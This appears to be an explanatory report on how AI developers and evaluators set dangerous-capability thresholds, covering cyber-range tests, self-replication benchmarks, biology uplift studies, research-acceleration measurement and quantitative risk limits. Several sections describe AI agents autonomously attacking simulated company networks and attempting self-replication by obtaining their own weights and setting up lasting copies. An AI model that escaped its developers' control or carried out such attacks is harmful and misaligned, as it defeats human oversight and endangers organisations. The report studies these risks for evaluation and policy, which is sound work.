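Zhou and colleagues, Burden and colleagues, and Romero and colleagues set no hazard threshold on these scales and report no tests on long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The *Nature* supplement leaves safety-related demands to future work. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the preprint's co-authors writes that they believe the method could make AI models safer. To set a hazard threshold with this method, researchers would have to rate real dangerous tasks, or harmless tasks that closely resemble them, and then check that models above the threshold succeed and models below it fail.

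They would also need harder questions. o1's average score over the abilities that Burden and colleagues chose was already 5.33, above the highest level in the rubrics. Scores this high depend heavily on an artificial point that Zhou and colleagues added to each model's curve, which assumes a success rate of zero at level 20 and has half the weight in the fit. The point matters little for a model that fails most level-5 questions, but for one that answers most of them correctly, it largely determines where the curve crosses 50%. Today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so the current questions would probably distinguish poorly between them.

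Adding harder questions of the same kind wouldn't cover long tasks. The existing questions are in text and have answers that a program can grade, and the researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid solutions. Breaking into a company's network can take days of using tools, noticing mistakes and changing plans. The Volume scale reflects how long a task takes, but not whether a model can recover from an error halfway through. The 18 scales also have no separate rating for planning, even though the researchers developed them from a list of 14 abilities that includes "planning and sequential decision-making and acting".

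## Whether the system can complete the whole dangerous task

Some developers and evaluators argue that an AI system becomes dangerous when it can carry out a harmful operation from start to finish without human help, regardless of how its skills compare with people's. They favor this threshold because the most direct way to find out whether a model can complete a long operation is to have it try one. A model that takes over a well-defended network meets the threshold even if it works clumsily, but a specialist's knowledge is not enough if the model always gets stuck halfway.

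### The wording in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses this idea at both of its levels for cybersecurity. A model can reach High by automating cyber operations end to end against "reasonably hardened" targets. It can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". The levels differ in how well defended the target is and how much of the strategy the model has to work out itself.

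Meta's 2025 framework similarly lists the automated "end-to-end compromise" of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta rates a model Moderate, High or Critical based on whether the model, in the form Meta plans to release, could enable a catastrophic scenario. A model could therefore get a higher rating if Meta planned to publish its weights (its trained parameters) than if Meta kept them private.

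Meta also counts only "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. This makes the threshold depend on what competitors have released. Once one company has released a model that can complete an attack, a second company could argue that its own model adds nothing. The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add too little to cross a threshold but together add a lot.

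OpenAI based its first Critical rating partly on tests with real software. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI's other definition of Critical requires this ability across "many" hardened systems, but the framework gives no number, so the company still had to judge whether it had seen enough evidence.

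### Replication tests

Tests that METR ran in 2023 strongly influenced whole-task thresholds. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (METR, 2023) examined whether an AI agent could acquire money and computing power, make copies of itself, and adapt to obstacles. METR called this combination autonomous replication and adaptation. It is a natural danger threshold because a developer can switch off a system that runs only on the developer's computers, but may be unable to stop one that keeps setting up copies elsewhere.

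METR built four simple agents from the language models of the time and gave them 12 tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest. METR warned that these results did not rule out replication by the next generation of models, especially if nobody tested them during training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made the tests more detailed in *RepliBench* (2025). It divided replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's own weights, copying the model onto new computers, and staying there for a long time, and tested these with 86 tasks in 20 families. Given ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the families. When AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine families. The models had trouble passing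 identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

A better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is a low bar. If the attempts are independent, a model reaches it by succeeding about 7% of the time. *RepliBench* also tests the parts of replication separately, so a model could pass 15 of the 20 task families and still fail to replicate because one of the other five was indispensable. Only a complete run would show whether a model can combine the parts to replicate.

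### Cyber ranges

AISI runs complete operations in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and the attack on it has 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8. The best single run at any budget completed 22 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

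AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results from the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the model to find. The models received a goal, gaining administrative control of the fictional company's research systems, and no further instructions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

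| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

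The test fits part of OpenAI's wording closely, since the models had only a goal and had to work out the attack themselves. It fits "hardened targets" less well. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection but no security staff or AI system responding to the intrusion. A real security team might notice an attacker during 15 hours of activity. AISI had also turned off one standard protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organizations use.

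Other conditions could have made the result too low. AISI notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the attack might improve performance. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This is appropriate for measuring capability, but it means the success rates don't describe what an ordinary user could do with the public version.

### Writing a precise criterion

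A phrase like "end-to-end attack on a hardened target" becomes a usable threshold only when someone specifies the test. One version might be:

*A model crosses the threshold if it gains control of an agreed simulated network in at least 3 of 30 attempts, starting from outside, with standard security tools, no human help, and a budget of $1,000 per attempt.*

The details of a threshold can determine which models cross it. If the budget were $200 instead of $1,000, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have completed at least half its runs on Zero Energy, because its median cost was $168, but GPT-6 Astra would have completed fewer than half. A threshold that required success in half the attempts at $200 would therefore apply to only one of the models, although both solved the range in every completed run. That would make little sense as a measure of danger, because an attacker who can spend $200 can probably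 spend $429. The budget should reflect what an attacker could afford rather than what is convenient for the evaluator.

The number of attempts matters most when a model fails. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one out of 20 sets of ten runs. To rule out a success rate of 10% with 95% confidence, evaluators need 29 runs without a success. To rule out a rate of 1%, they need 299. At $168 a run, that would cost about $5,000 and $50,000, respectively. It takes fewer runs to show that a model is capable. Twelve successes in 12 runs indicate, with the same confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions.

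Whether a model can complete the task also depends on its tools. It may fail with a plain command line but succeed with software that keeps notes, divides up the work and restarts failed programs. Since attackers can build such software, evaluators should test with the best version they can make and record exactly what they used so that others can repeat the test.

### How steps and attempts change the odds

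A model that is reliable at each step of an operation can still be unreliable at the whole operation. If it has a 90% chance of completing each of ten independent steps, it has about a 35% chance of completing all ten. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success, so a model with a 10% chance of completing the whole operation on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

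One formula covers both effects, with p as the success rate per step, n as the number of steps and k as the number of attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p^n)^k

| Success rate per step | Ten steps, one attempt | Ten steps, ten attempts | 32 steps, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 68% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | over 99% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99% | 73% |

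The model in the top row would fall below a threshold that requires success in half of single attempts, but it is more likely than not to succeed at least once if an attacker can try ten times. Ten attempts are realistic for someone testing software at home, who can start again after a wrong guess, but perhaps not for someone whose wrong guess sets off an alarm in a company's network.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, which is rarely true of real operations. A model that detects a failed step can repeat it. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can retry each step once, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than being slightly better at each step. Tests of isolated steps don't measure this ability to recover, which is a good reason to test the whole task.

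Failures can also have a common cause, in which case repeating the attempt doesn't help. Suppose a model can always break into one network in ten and never into the other nine. Ten attempts on one randomly chosen network still give it only a 10% chance of getting in, whereas one attempt on each of ten networks gives it about a 65% chance of getting into at least one. The first case applies to a spy who wants one laboratory's secrets, and the second to a criminal group that would accept any victim. Testing a model many times on one range helps evaluators estimate the spy's chances on that network, but they need a variety of ranges to estimate the criminal group's chances.

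### Why biology is harder to test

Evaluators cannot responsibly test whether a model can make a biological weapon by letting it make one. Even a test that stopped just before the end could create dangerous material or instructions. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology nevertheless includes a whole-task definition, under which a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the full process of engineering or making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI would have to use indirect evidence to judge whether a model had met this definition.

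Biological work is also physical, takes weeks, and is usually done by people. Every attempt in a laboratory study needs staff, supplies and time, whereas testers can run the same attack on a cyber range a dozen times in a few days, restoring the network after each one.

Evaluators test parts of the dangerous task or harmless substitutes for it. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) has 322 questions about problems that arise in laboratory work. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of questions chosen to fit their specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The test covers practical knowledge that textbooks often omit, but it doesn't measure whether a system can carry out an experiment.

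*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) came closer to testing a whole task. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of harmless tasks that together resembled work with a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core sequence, which is no meaningful difference, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models were from mid-2025 and far weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence about current risk. But the study shows why partial results can mislead, since someone who saw only the results for individual tasks might have expected more people with AI help to finish.

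Multiplying the results of separate tests isn't a good substitute either, because small errors compound. If evaluators think a model succeeds at each of five steps between 60% and 80% of the time, their estimate for the whole task runs from 8% to 33%. The laboratory study's result also depends on the skill levels of the novices who took part. In biology, a whole-task threshold can be worded without mentioning novices or experts, but the available tests often still rely on them.

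### Thresholds based on the speed of research

Developers can also define a threshold by an effect in the world. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, is met when AI progress has doubled in speed. Zinner explains that, under Anthropic's policy, this means a year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress, because engineers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

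Speed alone is not enough to meet the threshold. The new pace must be compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

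Outsiders can't easily measure any of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks show what AI systems can do but not how much they are speeding up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside a company, which METR obtained in the fall of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

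METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's capability index has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's models, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

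The cause of the acceleration is as hard to establish as its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Suppose this means 80% of the added speed. Without AI, progress would then have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. On this reading, progress was nearly twice as fast as in the past, but well short of twice as fast as Anthropic would have managed without AI.

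The threshold was also hard to apply to models close to it. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

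Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but this did not settle the disagreement about the past, because the declaration relied partly on what the company expected from future models. Using expectations has a clear advantage, since benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. Anthropic had acknowledged in a securities filing on November 2 that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

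A forecast is harder to check than a test result. Anthropic doesn't specify in its filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Readers can see that a company crossed its own threshold, but can't work out how another company would apply the same rule. A cyber range test is far narrower, but anyone with access to the range and the model could repeat it.

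### Does a whole-task threshold react too late?

Critics object that a model may become dangerous before it can complete an operation alone. An attacker doesn't need a fully autonomous system if a person can do the part it can't. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 1% of the time at the tenth. It completes the operation alone in less than 1% of attempts. If a person does the tenth step and always succeeds, the figure rises to 91%. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results don't directly address this concern.

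AI research raises the same problem. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's argument for overlooking that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A large speed-up in which people still do some of the work would not cross a threshold that requires a model to replace every researcher.

Whole-task success can also appear suddenly. In the table above, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 32-step operation from 3% to 73%. Steady improvement in the steps therefore looks like almost no progress at first and then like a leap. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Someone who looked only at complete successes would have seen no sign of danger in one generation of models and near-certain success in the next.

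Supporters of whole-task thresholds can reply that evaluators can treat partial completion as a warning line, at which a developer tightens security and prepares stronger safeguards. The strictest obligations would then apply only at full completion. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly.

The results from The Last Ones suggest that this can work. A model available by February 2026 would have reached a warning line set at 16 of the 32 steps in any single run, and the first complete success came in April. But two months is a short time to secure a company's systems, so a useful line would have to be lower. A line at eight steps, for instance, would give more time, but it would also apply to models that are further from completing the attack.

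A step count can mislead because some steps are harder than others. If the hardest comes last, a model can complete 31 of 32 steps and still be far from finishing. Counting steps also requires a known route. AISI could list the steps in The Last Ones because it had designed the attack, but it did not build a route into Zero Energy, and models may find several. For a range like this, evaluators would have to define milestones that any successful attack must pass, such as gaining access to a protected part of the network.

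Another way to get an early warning is to make the test easier than the real threshold. Evaluators could give the model hints, a larger budget or a head start, and treat success as a sign that a later model will succeed without this help. This method doesn't require a list of steps. It also helps with the concern about human attackers, because a model that succeeds after one hint from an expert is probably already useful to an expert.

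This approach causes more false alarms. They would be hard to justify if the developer had to stop work each time, but they are acceptable if crossing the warning line only leads to more testing and better security. OpenAI took this kind of precaution with Astra before it had confirmed the Critical rating.

In cybersecurity, then, evaluators can run both the easier test and the full one, so the objection about timing is mainly a reason to add an earlier line. The objection is stronger in biology, where a warning line may be the only one anyone can safely test. Developers would have to decide, without testing the whole task, how to treat a model that has passed every partial test.

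## Estimating the probability and size of harm

When evaluators can't safely test a whole dangerous task, they have to judge how likely a model is to lead to harm and how bad that harm would be. Some researchers would define the threshold by that judgment in every field. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for limits on the probability and size of harm, whatever capability causes it, and calls these limits risk thresholds. For instance, a company might have to show that its model would not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

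Company frameworks often specify the size of a harm but not its probability. OpenAI's definition of "severe" harm and xAI's definition of catastrophic misuse both do this. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports xAI's definition as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Size alone can't separate safe models from dangerous ones, because almost any capable model adds some tiny chance of a disaster that large.

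Koessler and colleagues mainly argue that capability is only one cause of harm. Harm also depends on how many people want to attack, their access to the model and society's defenses, which a capability threshold leaves out. A risk threshold also puts different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, a company could unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. And if the company sets the limit before estimating the risk, it can't decide afterward that whatever number it got is acceptable.

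### Using a risk limit directly or indirectly

To use a risk threshold directly, a company estimates a model's risk before release and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. Most other industries that have risk thresholds use them this way.

In indirect use, a company or regulator starts with the risk limit and works backward to find the capability at which the risk would exceed it. To do this, it builds a risk model, which estimates each step from an AI model's capability to harm. The capability it finds becomes the threshold, and developers test for it in the usual way. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to decide which protections power plants need.

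An invented example shows how both work. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt a certain attack once a year, 0.5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50 million. The expected yearly loss is:

200 × 0.005 × $50 million = $50 million

Evaluators think a new model would raise the success rate to 1.5%. The expected loss would then be $150 million a year, $100 million more than without the model. This increase is the most the regulator in this example allows.

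But the evaluators can't know the new success rate so precisely. Suppose it could be anywhere from 0.7% to 3%.

| Success rate | Expected successes per year | Expected yearly loss | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (without the model) | 1 | $50 million | |
| 0.7% | 1.4 | $70 million | $20 million |
| 1.5% | 3 | $150 million | $100 million |
| 3% | 6 | $300 million | $250 million |

The range runs from a fifth of the limit to two and a half times it. A developer could cite the low figure to defend releasing the model, and a critic could cite the high one to oppose it, so the rule has to specify which estimate counts. It could use the average, or it could require 90% confidence that the added loss is below $100 million. The second version could block a release because the estimate is too uncertain, even if the average is below the limit.

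Only one number in the example is uncertain, which is unrealistic. If a higher success rate also attracted another 200 groups, the middle estimate of the added loss would rise to $250 million.

To use the same limit indirectly, the regulator would first calculate that risk reaches the limit at a success rate of 1.5%. Evaluators would then estimate which test result corresponds to that real-world rate, perhaps using success rates from full-task tests. Suppose their best guess is a model that can complete 16 steps of a simulated attack, but they can't rule out that ten steps would be enough. A cautious regulator would set the capability threshold at ten steps. The uncertainty is as large as before, but the regulator deals with it once, when setting the threshold, instead of arguing about it before every release.

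Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. Companies would define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely primarily on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also support using risk thresholds directly, but think that risk estimates should inform decisions rather than determine them until the estimates are more reliable. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, rather than automatically cancel the release.

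Very different risks can also have the same expected loss. An average loss of $100 million a year could mean two $50 million attacks every year, or a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster. For accidents that kill people, regulators usually set several limits, each pairing a number of deaths with a probability.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have had numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples:

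| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below one in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at one in 10,000 per year, acceptable at one in a million |
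| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at one in a billion per year, acceptable at one in 100 billion |

The gap between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" is deliberate. In many industries, including UK nuclear power, operators whose risk falls in the gap must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

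The aviation limit is numerically 100,000 times lower than the upper nuclear one, but the two use different units. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could have about a three-in-a-million chance of such a failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 would have about a 3% chance of at least one. The Swiss and British limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people can be compared more directly because both are yearly, and they differ by a factor of 100,000. Regulators have not agreed on a level of risk that AI companies could copy.

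AI also has no obvious unit for measuring risk like the flight-hour or the plant-year. If a limit allowed each model to add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and companies released 100 models a year, together they could add one percentage point. Koessler and colleagues suggest that measuring risk over 12 months might suit companies' planning, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. They also think the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. By comparison, US nuclear regulators consider people within a mile of the plant for one limit and within 50 miles for another.

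The regulator also has to decide how many kinds of harm each limit should cover. US rules for rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which hardly changed the total. But a regulator that divided AI misuse into 30 scenarios and limited each to 30 in a million would allow about nine times as much risk as the combined rocket limit.

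For dangers that already exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, because the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of harm. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline for measuring the increase is hard to choose. If it includes competitors' models, as in Meta's "net new" rule, risk can creep up with each new model.

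### What five experts made of a hacking test

Using any of these limits requires estimating the probability or size of harm. Because AI has caused few large disasters, researchers rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' numerical judgments. SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, has tried to use these judgments to convert benchmark scores into probabilities.

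*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step in an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group tries to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. The study still relied on human performance to measure difficulty. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest of the five tasks in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

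Seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating, which left five. They thought the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all the tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The final answers for the second-hardest task show why the upper range is so wide. The experts had discussed each task in two groups. The three estimates from one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two from the other were both 33%. The first group therefore thought the model would add at least 30 percentage points, while the second thought it would add eight.

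Both groups had the same information about the model, but they disagreed about what the puzzles measured. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve such hard problems. The second thought that real malware work is much messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. A more exact Cybench score would not have settled this. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real attacks more closely, and conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help.

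### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's larger project covers whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. Each uses the same basic formula as the invented example:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

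One model of cyberattacks divides the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. The steps include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving to other computers. An attack succeeds only if every step in the model succeeds, and experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one worked.

The researchers first estimated every factor without AI, using incident reports, case studies and expert advice. They then estimated how the factors would change with models that could solve progressively harder tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws.

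Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. Even for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, the full set of questions required 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of possible losses.

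This took too much of the experts' time to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers could compare the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower.

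Errors like these grow when the model multiplies the factors. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is about 1/37 of the correct value. In the SaferAI comparison, human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger.

The estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers think the reductions were partly an artifact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, which removed some of the largest possible losses and lowered the average. The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that a factor with AI would be only a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the original value.

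Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see which estimates they disagree with. A reader who thinks the result is too low can check whether the reason is the estimated number of attackers, the chance of getting into the network or the size of the loss.

The formula also treats each factor as fixed for a given level of AI, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other. A more profitable attack attracts more criminals, and companies that lose a lot of money improve their security. An expert who estimates the total loss directly can take these reactions into account, but others can't tell which assumptions produced the estimate.

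### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object that most company thresholds for cyberattacks are vaguely worded yes-or-no cutoffs, and would replace them with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others, and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. SaferAI's models are fairly simple networks of this kind.

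Here is a two-variable example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. If it can, the chance of an intolerable amount of fraud next year is 10%. If it can't, the chance is 2%. The overall chance is:

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 4.4%

If new tests raised the chance that the model writes at an expert level to 90%, the overall chance of intolerable fraud would rise from 4.4% to 9.2%, and analysts would not have to start again. They can also use the network to reason backward from harm to capability. If intolerable fraud did occur, the probability that the model had the ability would rise from the original 30% to about 68%, because 3 of the original 4.4 percentage points come from the case where the model has it. In a large network, analysts can use this kind of reasoning to find which capabilities are most likely to push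 risk over a limit, so it suits the indirect use of risk thresholds.

Jackson and colleagues want to fill these networks with incident records, test results and expert opinion. One way to combine them is to treat an expert's opinion as a small set of observations. An estimated success rate of 10% might count as two successes in 20 attempts. If investigators then record 16 successes in 80 real attempts, the combined estimate is 18 in 100, or 18%. The more real attempts they record, the less the expert's opinion affects the estimate.

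Jackson and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because it has more data than other areas, but information about attacks that use AI is still scarce. Reports from security companies may exaggerate the threats their products protect against. Someone also has to keep revising the network's structure, because new evidence can change its probabilities but can't add a missing kind of attack. They work through phishing as a case study but don't propose a specific threshold.

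### Forecasting an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest attempt to estimate biological risk from AI. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

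The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or about one every 330 years. If AI matched a top team of virologists on the laboratory questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, the median estimate rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years.

The condition that raises the estimate is therefore a human skill tier. Another of the survey's scenarios also uses one, assuming that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. The outcome is a number of deaths and doesn't refer to novices or experts, but the forecasters needed a description of what the AI could do, and the survey described it by comparison with people.

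Even without further AI progress, the estimated risk is far above the limits in other industries. It is 3,000 times the one-in-a-million level that British regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and the epidemic would kill at least 100 times as many. The comparison is rough because the forecast covers every laboratory and attacker in the world. But if a regulator copied a limit on total risk from another industry, the world would have exceeded it before AI added any risk.

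The survey's risk estimates also depended on safeguards and laws, which a capability test doesn't measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median estimate of 1.25% for the scenario where AI helps half of non-experts. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. These measures removed almost 90% of the estimated added risk, although the model's abilities were the same. An AI developer can't impose the screening rule, however, so whether its model meets a risk limit could depend on legislators.

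Medians don't show how much the respondents disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues give the spread of estimates from a later survey of 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median estimate of the yearly risk was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents put it at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. With a limit of 0.1%, the choice of forecasters could easily determine whether the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

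The respondents also predicted the results of the laboratory trial that compared novices with and without AI. They expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median prediction of 40%. When 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate of that risk fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so better evidence does not explain all of this agreement.

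Parry and colleagues then asked what a future trial would imply, which gives a regulator the information needed to work backward:

| Share of beginners with AI who complete the core tasks | Median yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A regulator who accepted these medians and wanted to keep the risk below 0.7% would set the capability threshold at a 25% success rate among beginners in a trial. Because people disagreed widely about the present risk, a cautious regulator would choose a lower threshold.

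There is also reason to doubt "if-then" forecasts like these. Most people in the first survey expected AI to match the team of virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Based on the first survey's forecasts, the estimated risk should then have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%. The later survey, taken after that result, still had a median of 0.3%. The two surveys questioned different groups and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that forecasters may change their minds less than they predict when a model passes the test.

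### From a capability threshold to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a risk model to a threshold at which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps produce attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. The model covers only attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people. It estimates how many people could carry out an attack, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

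| | Yearly chance before the threshold | Yearly chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' 90% range | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% to 3.3% |

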